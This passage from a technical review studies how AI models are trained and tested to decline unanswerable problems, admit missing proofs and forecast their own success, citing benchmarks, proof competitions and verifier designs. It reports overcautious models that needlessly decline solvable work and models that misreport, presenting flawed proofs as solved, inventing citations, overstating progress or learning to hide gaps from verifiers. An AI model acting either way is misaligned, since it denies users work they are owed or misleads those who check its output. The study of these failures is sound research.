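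About 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. On the answerable ones, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a decline −1, so declining was worse than being wrong. This trains different behavior from the three-valued reward. A model should guess if it has no chance of solving a problem but thinks the problem is probably sound, because a wrong answer earns 0 while declining has a negative expected reward. Even when the model can explain perfectly what would be missing, declining is worthwhile only if the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The reward therefore suits questions with missing information but discourages a model from admitting that a sound problem is too hard for it.

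Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on SUM, a set of altered maths problems. On their own test, the finished model declined 68% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and gave a correct explanation for 55% of them, up from under 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52% and explained 47%. The comparison favours the trained model because the test questions came from the same datasets as the imitation examples, plus some from SUM.

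The model's ability to explain why it declined came mostly from the imitation stage. With the full training, it explained correctly 55% of the time. Without the imitation stage, it declined almost as often, at 65%, but explained correctly only 8.5% of the time. Removing the extra reward for a good explanation lowered correct explanations only to 50%. A 32-billion-parameter model prompted with five examples reached 60%, which suggests that someone with access to a larger model may not need this training.

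### Where examples of declining come from

Most models decline so seldom that training has few declines to reward. *Knowing When to Quit*, by Guan, Zeng and colleagues (not the paper of the same title by Davidov and colleagues), tested five models on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine three to eight numbers into a target. The models ranged from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.2. Four never declined unless the prompt encouraged it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 declined less than 1% of the time. When the prompt did encourage it, the two largest models declined noticeably more often, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b still never did.

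Between 57% and 68% of failed attempts, depending on difficulty, ended in a plausible but wrong solution. In one, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 and gave an expression that equals 0.6. Another 30–40% kept trying new combinations without end, and the rest repeated themselves.

Guan and colleagues then examined Qwen3-32B more closely, counting a puzzle as within its ability if it succeeded in more than half of repeated attempts. In 20% of cases the model answered a puzzle beyond its ability, and in 3.4% it declined one within its ability. These are shares of all cases and depend partly on how many hard puzzles the test contained, so the trend with difficulty is more informative. As the puzzles got harder, the model declined fewer of those beyond its ability (from 100% down to 30%) and more of those within it (from 0 up to 10%). The prompt had made the model more cautious, but it was still not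 good at choosing which puzzles to decline.

Their training method, Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning (CaRL), uses the three-valued reward and makes its own examples of declining. For every wrong attempt, the software does the following:

1. It keeps the reasoning up to the final answer and removes the answer.
2. It inserts "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:".
3. It has the model add a short summary of what it tried.
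4. It gives this version a reward of 0 and adds it to the group beside the original, which keeps its −1.

If all eight attempts are wrong, adding eight declines brings the group's mean score to −0.5. Each decline then has an advantage of +1 and each error −1, whereas the eight errors alone gave the model nothing to learn from. The added declines score 0, so they can't change whether the mean is above or below 0. On a problem the model usually solves, declining therefore still scores below average.

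Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Countdown puzzles with four, six and eight numbers, and also tested them on Sudoku. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, followed by the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

| Training | Countdown, 8B | Countdown, 14B | Sudoku, 8B | Sudoku, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7%, 65.5% | 63.3%, 78.6% | 46.9%, 89.4% | 50.8%, 80.5% |
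| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.1%, 99.0% | 56.4%, 95.0% | 43.3%, 85.0% | 43.6%, 83.0% |
| Three-valued reward only | 62.7%, 99.0% | 68.2%, 23.0% | 44.6%, 86.0% | 48.4%, 79.0% |
| Imitation of solutions and refusals | 59.1%, 17.0% | 63.1%, 15.0% | 0%, 5.0% | 0%, 10.0% |
| CaRL | 61.0%, 7.0% | 67.3%, 1.0% | 46.3%, 43.0% | 44.9%, 36.0% |

CaRL cut wrong answers on Countdown from about 26% to 3% of all attempts in the 8B model, and from 29% to 0.3% in the 14B model. Accuracy rose by 1.3 and 4.0 points, but practice on Countdown should raise it even without CaRL. Ordinary training took the 8B model to 64.1%, about 3 points higher than CaRL did. It lowered the 14B model's accuracy, which may have been a bad run. A better comparison for that model is training with the three-valued reward alone, which reached an accuracy 1 point higher than CaRL's.

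On Sudoku, CaRL cut wrong answers from 47% to 23% of all attempts in the 8B model and from 40% to 20% in the 14B model. Accuracy hardly changed in the 8B model but fell by 5.9 points in the 14B model. With only 100 puzzles, some of that fall could be chance.

After training with the three-valued reward alone, the 8B model answered wrongly, rather than declining, in 99% of its failures. Guan and colleagues attribute this to too few declines during training. But in the same experiments, the untrained 8B model declined about 14% of the time. If the training prompt was the same, most groups of 16 attempts would have included one or two declines. Perhaps few of those counted, because the reward recognized only explicit phrases of refusal.

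The reward also doesn't check the summary. In one eight-number puzzle with a target of 151, the CaRL model's best attempt reached 89, but its reply claimed it had "nearly reached the target". The puzzle had a solution, and the model correctly reported that it hadn't found one, but its claim would have misled a user deciding whether to continue from its partial work.

Training on supervised examples instead of converted failures has worked poorly here. The models that imitated solutions and refusals did well on Countdown, but they solved no Sudoku puzzles and declined more than 90% of them. They had apparently learned to decline anything unfamiliar. Their learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, was 80 times that of the reinforcement learning runs, so a lower rate might have done less damage. When Damani and colleagues began RLCR on maths with just 500 written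 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

Sometimes a model needs to see examples of declining before reinforcement learning can teach it to decline. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended maths with reinforcement learning alone, it never declined. They then first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning, that model declined 39% of the problems. Using "I don't know" for the questions Granite had got wrong, instead of a random selection, led to fewer right answers and more wrong ones. Jha and colleagues think this was because about 60% of the model's replies were then "I don't know", too many for the later training to recover from. The number of such examples may therefore matter more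 than how they are chosen.

### How to detect excessive declining

Some measures improve as a model becomes too cautious to be useful. Only 5% of the imitation-trained 8B model's Sudoku failures were wrong answers, the lowest share, because it declined nearly everything. Reports on this kind of training therefore also need to include false abstentions.

Comparing a model only with its version before training can also hide the problem. Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2% with training, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the training didn't sacrifice performance on them. But a model trained the same way without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% and needlessly declined only 0.5% of the answerable questions, whereas Abstain-R1 declined 20.4%. Adding unanswerable questions to the training therefore led to about 10 fewer right answers per 100 answerable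 questions. When the training didn't penalize needless declining, the model declined even more of the answerable questions, 36%.

If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, a model with Abstain-R1's rates would correctly decline 34 of them and needlessly decline 194 of the other 950, so only about 15% of its declines would be justified. Developers should estimate this percentage for the mix of questions they expect, because most tests contain far more unanswerable questions than real use does.

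A third check is to ask the declined questions again. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with their logic puzzles. They let the model trained with a penalty of 1 retry each declined puzzle until it answered, up to a limit of 64 attempts. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones from about 3% to 7%. The model therefore got nearly four in five right among the puzzles it first declined and later answered, so it had declined many that it could solve. These declines did little harm here because trying again took little compute, but a user who received only the first reply would have gone without an answer.

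These checks should cover several subjects and be repeated during training. Testing on Countdown alone would have missed the collapse on Sudoku, and testing only at step 80 would have made a model that later recovered look like a failure.

### Whether the training improves the trade-off

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, raise the most serious objection to training of this kind. Their benchmark has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about *Minecraft*. The unanswerable ones concern features whose wiki pages appeared after March 2025, such as the protection copper horse armour gives, and the models can search only an older copy of the wiki. A good reply is that the information is missing. Replying that copper horse armour doesn't exist counts as a failure, because the older wiki can't establish that.

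Three of the models, Abstain-R1 and two versions of Trust-Align, were trained to abstain. All three declined more of the unanswerable questions than the models they started from, but they also declined more of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues compared these results with those of 27 other models and concluded that the training made the three models abstain more without improving the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining.

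Trust-Align taught the model something about which questions to decline. The trained model declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 43.6% of the answerable ones. To match that 89.3% by declining at random, the original model would have had to refuse about 83% of the questions it would otherwise have answered, and would then have attempted at most 17% of the answerable ones. The trained model was still far from good. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no such training, declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

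The same test works for the other methods. The table gives the change in right and wrong answers, in percentage points, and the number of right answers given up for each wrong one avoided. The last column gives that ratio for a model that declines at random. The wrong-answer figures for CaRL are calculated from the published scores.

| Training and test | Compared with | Right | Wrong | Given up per error avoided | At random |
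|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL 8B, Countdown | Right-or-wrong reward | −3.1 | −32.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| CaRL 8B, graduate-level science | No training | −1.5 | −17.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| CaRL 14B, Sudoku | No training | −5.9 | −19.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, MATH, penalty 1 | Penalty 0 | −1.0 | −5.2 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, MATH, penalty 10 | Penalty 0 | −25.7 | −8.7 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
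| Qwen-3-4B, medical questions, 0.3 for declining | No training, may decline | −17.4 | −17.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Granite, MATH, random examples first | Reinforcement learning alone | −31.0 | −8.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The training is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is at least this ratio. CaRL is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only a third as much harm as a right answer does good. CaRL is also the strongest case against the objection, because the science questions and Sudoku were unlike anything in its training. The objection also doesn't apply to Reinforced Hesitation on MATH when the penalty is 1. Its models do better still in sequence, where the most cautious model answers first and each model passes the problems it declines to the next. A sequence of four models got 88.5% of the problems right and 6.9% wrong, using about 1.5 model calls per problem. The model trained without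 a penalty got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong.

The results of Jha and colleagues show the same trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping right answers. Their best Qwen model lost one right answer for each error it avoided, so it gained nothing unless errors do more harm than right answers do good. On maths, Granite did worse than it would have by declining at random. Before training, Abstain-R1 declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Afterwards it declined unanswerable questions far more often, so it had clearly learned to tell the two apart on its own test. On the *Minecraft* questions, which were new to it and came with retrieved documents, it still did no better than the existing trade-off.

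Thakur and colleagues didn't test CaRL, Reinforced Hesitation or RLCR, so those methods might also do worse on questions that come with documents. Random declining is also a weak baseline. A better comparison would take the model without this training, withhold its least confident answers until it declines as often as the trained model, and count the right and wrong answers that remain. The closest published result is on MATH, where Reinforced Hesitation beat RLCR with a threshold, but RLCR itself requires special training. A developer whose model already gives a usable confidence score should try a threshold on that score first, since it needs no training and is easy to reverse.

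## Getting a model to admit that it has no proof

Rewarding a model for declining to answer requires a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the answer is a number, a program can immediately compare it with the known answer. A proof is harder to check because every step must follow from earlier steps or established results, and a single bad step can ruin it. A flawed proof can have the same layout, vocabulary and confident tone as a sound one, so a reader may have to work through all of it to find the flaw.

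False claims of success waste the time of the people who check them. Suppose an expert needs a day to check each proof, and a system sends ten proofs, two of them sound. The expert spends ten days to get two results. If the system had admitted that it had no proof for six of the problems, the expert would have gotten the same two results in four days.

A system can rarely show that no proof exists. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, describes one reason. Resolution, a search method from 1965, will eventually find a proof of any valid statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. If the statement isn't valid, the search may run forever. An hour without a result can happen in either case, so unless the system finds a counterexample, it can honestly report only that it searched and found no proof.

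### The 2025 olympiad test

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students that requires full proofs. Each model made four attempts at each problem, and people with olympiad experience graded every attempt out of 7. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less.

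When the models failed an olympiad problem, they almost always claimed to have solved it, whereas people who fail usually know that they have. The exceptions were two attempts at the second problem in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution. The prompt asked for a comprehensive and detailed proof, which may have made such admissions less likely.

Many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem didn't need one, which Petrov and colleagues attribute to training that rewards a final answer. On the fifth problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, but then boxed only the number 2.

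The researchers also tried replacing the human graders with models, which received a grading scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, about 22 times the 0.9 points that people had given them. o4-mini came much closer to the human scores for some models, but it gave o1-pro 12.8 points where people had given 1.2. Training a model against graders like these would reward persuasive but wrong proofs.

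All these models are now old, and later ones are far better at writing proofs. The habit of presenting failures as solutions lasted longer.

### First Proof's first round

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. According to *First Proof* (2026), the project tests only the last and best-defined stage of research, proving the answer once the question is fixed. The first round, in February 2026, had ten problems. In the organizers' own trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, of which two held up, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

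By contrast, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, produced solutions to six of the problems that experts judged correct, and on the other four it returned "no solution found" or ran out of time. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says it generates, verifies and corrects candidate solutions in a loop, using web searches to check theorems and literature. "No solution found" means the search ended without a solution, whereas a timeout only shows that the search had not finished.

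Aletheia's checks also let a wrong proof through. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines two of Aletheia's solutions to problem 7. Solution 7B was valid. In solution 7A, the first of two arguments had a well-hidden fatal error about "multiplicity", and the second argument depended on the first.

The researchers' own checking agent, which used GPT-5.4, was also liable to miss this error. Specialists assume that the groups in problem 7 are linear, though not all such groups are, and an unguided checker tends to object to that assumption instead. To test whether the agent could find the real error, the researchers removed the second argument and wrote the assumption into the problem. A checker that rejects a proof for the wrong reason is unreliable even when its verdict is right, because it might reject a sound proof for the same reason.

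OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It revised its count of the solutions likely to be correct, with one version listing six (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and another listing five, without problem 2. The Sociable reports that mathematicians had found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Both counts relied on expert feedback, so people were still checking which proofs were correct after the model had finished.

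In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models in the first round together solved perhaps eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Harvard FAS reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that in some cases it could be hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done without mathematicians' help. For the next round, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

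### The refereed rounds

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty mathematicians graded the anonymized solutions in June, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For seven problems, at least one system's solution passed. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last, a problem in metric geometry.

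The most successful system was ProofCouncil, which has several models write and criticize proofs. Its developers (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues) count six passes in *ProofCouncil* (2026), but a later announcement by First Proof (2026) implies seven.

The referees received 39 of the 40 possible solutions from four systems on ten problems. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 6 was missing because of repeated timeouts at OpenAI's API, so no system chose to skip a problem, even the one that all four failed. They had little reason to skip any, because a wrong proof lowers a count of passes no more than a missing one does.

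The third round, in October 2026, introduced negative scores so that submitting nothing would be better than submitting a wrong proof. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a missing solution scored 0. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tested another system on the same problems, gives the official results and says that a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. It also reports that Siege, Anthropic's system, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems. The results chart on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page marks missing solutions only for Siege, so the other four systems presumably submitted solutions to all ten.

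| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Siege failed to deliver a correct proof for seven problems and submitted nothing for five of them. The other systems submitted something for every problem they failed, although some of those solutions may have acknowledged their gaps. All the solutions from Humanize, which is built on an open-weight model, contained major errors, so it would probably have scored higher by submitting nothing.

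Whether Siege's caution was worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong proof is. If a correct proof adds 1 to a system's score and an incorrect one subtracts $c$, Siege scores $3 - 2c$, MerLean $4 - 6c$ and GPT-6 Astra $7 - 3c$. Siege beats MerLean if $c$ is above 0.25, but beats GPT-6 Astra only if $c$ is above 4. ProofCouncil scores higher than Siege at any value of $c$, because it had more correct proofs and fewer incorrect ones.

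These comparisons don't show whether Siege declined the right problems. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so the five that Siege declined weren't beyond all current systems, but they may have been beyond Claude Opus 5.5. To find out, someone would have to make Siege submit its best attempt at each one and have referees grade the attempts.

### How a flawed proof hides its gap

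The June referees often saw solutions that treated routine steps in meticulous detail and hurried past the hardest ones. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, used the first-round organizers' notes on failed proofs to identify four patterns:

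- **Invented citations.** On a question in algebraic topology, several attempts cited lemmas that don't exist, and at least one seems to have invented an entire paper.
- **Unproved premises.** The proof presents a claim that needs an argument, or is false, as background knowledge.
- **A changed problem.** One question asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and ruled out building that distribution into the rules of the process. The model used a standard method that does exactly this.
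- **Local steps that may not fit together.** A model showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but never checked that the separate repairs were compatible where they overlapped.

The first problem of that round shows how an unproved premise works. It concerns a probability measure $\mu$ from quantum field theory in three dimensions. Shifting the measure means adding a fixed smooth function to every random outcome. Two measures are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero, and mutually singular if each gives probability 1 to a set of outcomes that the other gives probability 0. The question was whether $\mu$ and its shifted copy are equivalent. They are in fact mutually singular, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, concluded that they are equivalent. With $\mu_0$ for a simpler measure, the Gaussian free field, the reasoning amounts to this:

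1. $\mu$ is equivalent to $\mu_0$.
2. $\mu_0$ is equivalent to its own shifted copy.
3. Shifting two equivalent measures by the same function leaves them equivalent, so by step 1, shifted $\mu$ is equivalent to shifted $\mu_0$.
4. Therefore $\mu$ is equivalent to shifted $\mu$.

Step 2 is a real theorem, and steps 3 and 4 follow from the earlier steps. But step 1 is false in three dimensions, and it assumes away the difficulty that the question was meant to test. The model called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" without citing a source. Someone who checked only the references and the deductions would find nothing wrong.

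Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the first-round questions. All were wrong or incomplete, and each relied on at least one important claim without justifying it. Checking citations would not have caught the main errors. The researchers' software matched 16 of the 22 references to real papers and couldn't settle the other six, and they confirmed none as invented. The matching was lenient, and it accepted a reference to "J. H. Ravenel" although the mathematician's initials are D. C.

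To find unproved premises, the researchers searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had a second model judge each one in context. This caught a problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four misapplied a real result or used a rule where it doesn't hold, without any such phrase. Since every proof was flawed, the test can't show how often the method would wrongly flag a sound one. Eight proofs by one small model are also weak evidence of how common each pattern is in stronger systems.

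An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, saw similar problems while building a proof-writing system with stronger models. Their list of seven failures includes fabricated citations, neglect of the hardest steps and changes to the problem, such as proving a special case and presenting it as the whole theorem. The other four arise in the way the system works:

- One session writes a proof and then checks it, so the check inherits the reasoning behind the proof.
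- The model abandons its plan whenever a step becomes difficult.
- A single checker has too many things to look for and misses some.
- All the work depends on one model, including its blind spots.

### Adding a separate verifier

In QED, the model that checks a proof receives only the proof and the original problem, not the reasoning that produced the proof. The first stage compares the problem statement word by word with the original and checks whether cited sources contain the exact results claimed. The prover must also tag the key original step, so that the hardest part can't be buried among routine ones. A second stage goes through the logic line by line. Another model reads the reports and decides whether to accept the proof or start another round.

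An and colleagues tried QED on 18 research projects proposed by seven experts, and it solved five of them. With GPT-5.5, QED produced 214 candidate proofs. Its verifier accepted 17, and the experts accepted all 17 too. This is a good record, but 17 acceptances without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to about 16% at the 95% confidence level. The true uncertainty is larger, because several of the accepted proofs probably belonged to the same project. An and colleagues don't say how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

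In early versions, the researchers found that a model tends to overlook flaws in its own proofs even when it checks them in a separate call. Yet GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs in this result. Giving each checker a narrower task may have compensated for this tendency, but a proper test would compare different verifiers on the same proofs.

The reliability of a verifier's acceptances also depends on how many of the proofs it checks are sound. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of sound proofs and 10% of flawed ones. If 50 of 100 proofs are sound, it accepts on average 45 sound proofs and 5 flawed ones, so 90% of its acceptances are right. If only 2 are sound, it accepts on average 1.8 sound proofs and 9.8 flawed ones, so about 84% of its acceptances are wrong. An acceptance from the same verifier is therefore much weaker evidence on harder problems, where fewer proofs are sound.

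Repeated attempts make this worse. If each flawed proof has an independent 10% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of ten is accepted is about 65%.

ProofCouncil includes a safeguard against this. Its author model revises a proof in response to a critic model that normally remembers the earlier rounds. When that critic accepts a version, a new critic that hasn't seen the discussion must accept it too. On problem 10 of the June round, the critic with a memory accepted seven versions, and the new critic rejected all of them. The referees later judged the submitted solution incomplete, so the second check was right in this case.

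Such checking can be expensive. In October, ProofCouncil produced nine correct proofs for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra alone produced seven for $36, so each additional correct proof cost about $926. ProofCouncil also used other models and made more attempts, so checking accounts for only part of the gain.

### What the verifiers missed

The June referees disagreed with ProofCouncil's critic on two problems. On problem 8, a critic accepted a solution that relied on a technical claim that the cited papers don't prove. On problem 3, the critic rejected every version, although the referees judged the submitted solution correct and in need of only minor revisions.

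The referees' verdicts also allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if ProofCouncil had withheld every proof its critic rejected. It submitted nine solutions, and six passed. If the critic was right about the other seven problems, as Schmitt and colleagues' account implies, ProofCouncil would have submitted six solutions, and five would have passed. It would have withheld one good proof and two bad ones. Withholding solutions at random would, on average, have withheld two good proofs for every bad one, so the critic would have been a useful filter.

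Schmitt and colleagues later investigated the error on problem 8 by giving GPT-5.5 Pro more information in stages. When the model saw only the submission, it partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it recommended major revisions. It agreed that the central claim had no proof only after reading the referees' reports. An open problem would have no human solution or referees' reports to give the model.

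ProofCouncil's developers had also collected 30 open problems from researchers and sent them the results. Of the 21 reviewed outputs, five were complete solutions, two were promising but not yet fully checked, eight contained useful partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but made little progress. The remaining two solved easier versions of the problem.

With nine reviews still missing, no reviewer had reported that an output claiming to solve the stated problem was mathematically false. This suggests that ProofCouncil usually presented incomplete work as incomplete, which is much better than giving a false proof. Some outputs mainly explained why the problem was hard.

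Further rounds are unlikely to fix the kind of error seen in the two misread problems, because the critic gets the same statement as the author and can easily misread it in the same way. QED's word-by-word comparison would catch a changed statement, but not one that was copied correctly and misunderstood. An easy precaution is to have the system explain in plain words what it has proved and show this to the person who posed the problem before anyone checks the proof.

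Even human referees sometimes disagree about a solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the June reports into a test for automatic checkers and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. This makes the remaining verdicts more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the hardest cases.

Software can also record a technical error as a verdict. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro declared a problem solved based on two false claims. The Gemini and GPT verifiers rejected the proof on its merits, but the Claude verifier returned a technical error, which the software recorded as a third rejection. Treating an error as a rejection is safer than treating it as an approval, but it could make a sound proof look like a failed one. The software should record "no verdict" separately, just as a system should distinguish a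 timeout from a completed search that found nothing.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

A developer can also train the model that writes the proofs to report their flaws, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2 in 2025. The model writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward depends on both the quality of the proof, as judged by a trained verifier, and the accuracy of the self-assessment. The model always submits its attempt with a judgment of whether it works, whereas the three-valued reward for right, declined and wrong answers lets a model decline instead.

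Suppose the proof counts for 75% of the reward and the self-assessment for 25%, and the verifier judges the proof to be either sound or flawed.

| Verifier's verdict | Model claims a sound proof | Model admits a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flawed | 0 | 0.25 |

An accurate assessment of a given proof gets a higher reward than an inaccurate one. But an unsure model gets a higher reward on average by claiming success whenever it thinks the verifier is more than 50% likely to approve. That threshold is low for research mathematics, where an expert may take days to uncover a false claim. To raise it to 90%, the developer would have to penalize a false claim of success nine times as heavily as a needless admission of failure.

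The method also depends on the verifier catching gaps. If it misses one, a model that admits the gap gets 0.75, while a model that claims success gets 1. Over a long training run, a model could learn to put its gaps where the verifier tends to miss them, for example in claims that sound like standard results. DeepSeek trained the verifier partly by having another model check whether the flaws it reported were real. This discourages invented objections, but it doesn't help with flaws the verifier never reports.

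### Checking proofs in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write statements and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions and the rules of the logic. A writer can leave a gap by inserting "sorry", but Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete. Writing "this is a fundamental result" doesn't fill the gap, because Lean requires either a proof of that result or an explicit assumption. A model therefore can't pass off an unfinished proof as complete, provided someone checks the list of assumptions.

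Jiang and colleagues stress that this guarantee covers only the formal statement. A translation can compile and have a valid proof but differ in meaning from the original problem. Suppose a model has to prove something about all whole numbers above 10, but it mistakenly writes that the number is both above 10 and below 5. No number meets both conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about such numbers, but that proof is useless for the original problem.

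SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that for ten results OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered. This work usually takes much less effort than checking a long proof, since the reader can concentrate on the statement and definitions.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing papers with the solutions. A formal check of those solutions would not have exposed the mistake.

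Unchecked proofs can accumulate quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the unformalized results could contain errors. The warning is useful, but it doesn't identify which proofs are wrong. If 240 of the manuscripts had no Lean proof, assigning two referees to each would require 480 reports. First Proof's June round needed thirty experts to referee 39 solutions.

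Formalizing everything isn't always practical. Large formal proofs have taken experts a lot of work, partly because people first had to write the necessary definitions and supporting results. A model's failure to produce a Lean proof doesn't show that its informal proof is wrong, because the proof may need a definition that nobody has yet formalized. A good report would therefore give the informal argument and identify which steps Lean has accepted and which remain unchecked.

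A compromise that takes less work is to formalize only the step the argument most depends on. In the field theory example, this would be the claim that $\mu$ is equivalent to $\mu_0$. Because the claim is false, the model could not prove it from correct definitions and assumptions, and would have to leave that step visibly unproved. Someone would still have to define both measures in Lean first, which could be a substantial project.

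## Checking whether an agent recognizes a task it cannot complete

An agent that can't complete a task can tell its user in a forecast before it starts, by stopping partway through, or in its final report. Each of these needs a separate check. An agent that forecasts poorly may still report its failures honestly, so the user loses time but isn't misled. Another may forecast well but then falsely claim success, like the models that presented flawed proofs as complete.

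All three checks compare the agent's statements with what happened. The tester therefore needs to establish the outcome by a method the agent can't influence, such as tests the agent never sees.

### Forecasts before the work starts

To check forecasts, the tester asks the agent for its probability of success on each task and then has it attempt every task, including those it expects to fail. Suppose it predicts 80% for each of 50 tasks and completes 25. Its success rate is 50%, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% would complete 25 or fewer tasks in under one in 100,000 such tests.

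This overconfidence can cause a net loss when failed attempts do harm. If a completed task is worth 1 and a failed one is worth −2, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 67%. The agent would accept all 50 tasks based on a predicted total of 20, but the actual total would be −25.

As with confidence in answers, good calibration alone doesn't show which tasks to accept. The check also needs to measure discrimination, which is how often the success gets the higher forecast when a success is paired with a failure. Guessing scores 50%. Suppose the agent had predicted 95% for the 25 tasks it completed and 65% for the 25 it failed. It would still be overconfident by 30 points on average, but its discrimination would be 100%. A user who knew its record could accept the tasks with a 95% forecast and skip those with a 65% forecast.

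A good result is a gap no larger than chance would produce and discrimination well above 50%. With 50 tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of about 14 points, so a test this size can detect severe overconfidence but can't confirm good calibration.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

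The researchers then had each model decide whether to accept nine coding contracts, offered one at a time. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model learned the result of every contract it accepted. Half the contracts were within the model's ability, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. The researchers warned the models that some contracts were very challenging and told them to learn from past failures. After eight contracts, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

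Some models learned to decline more often. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time and its profits had risen, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The profitable models became only slightly better at telling the two kinds of contract apart. They earned more because they stopped accepting contracts they already had some doubt about. The models' choices were mostly consistent with their own forecasts of success, which suggests that developers should improve the forecasts before the decision rule. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in these two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed.

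A different test also suggests that models have a poor idea of their limits. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all wrote factual questions they clearly knew the answers to. The request is slightly paradoxical, because a model that can supply the right answer should also be able to choose it, but no model pointed this out.

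### Judgments during the work

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its estimate of whether it will succeed should become more accurate. A tester can check this by asking for a new estimate at fixed points in each run, then comparing the runs that eventually succeed with those that fail. Confidence should fall in the failing runs early enough to avoid some wasted work, without a similar fall in the successful ones.

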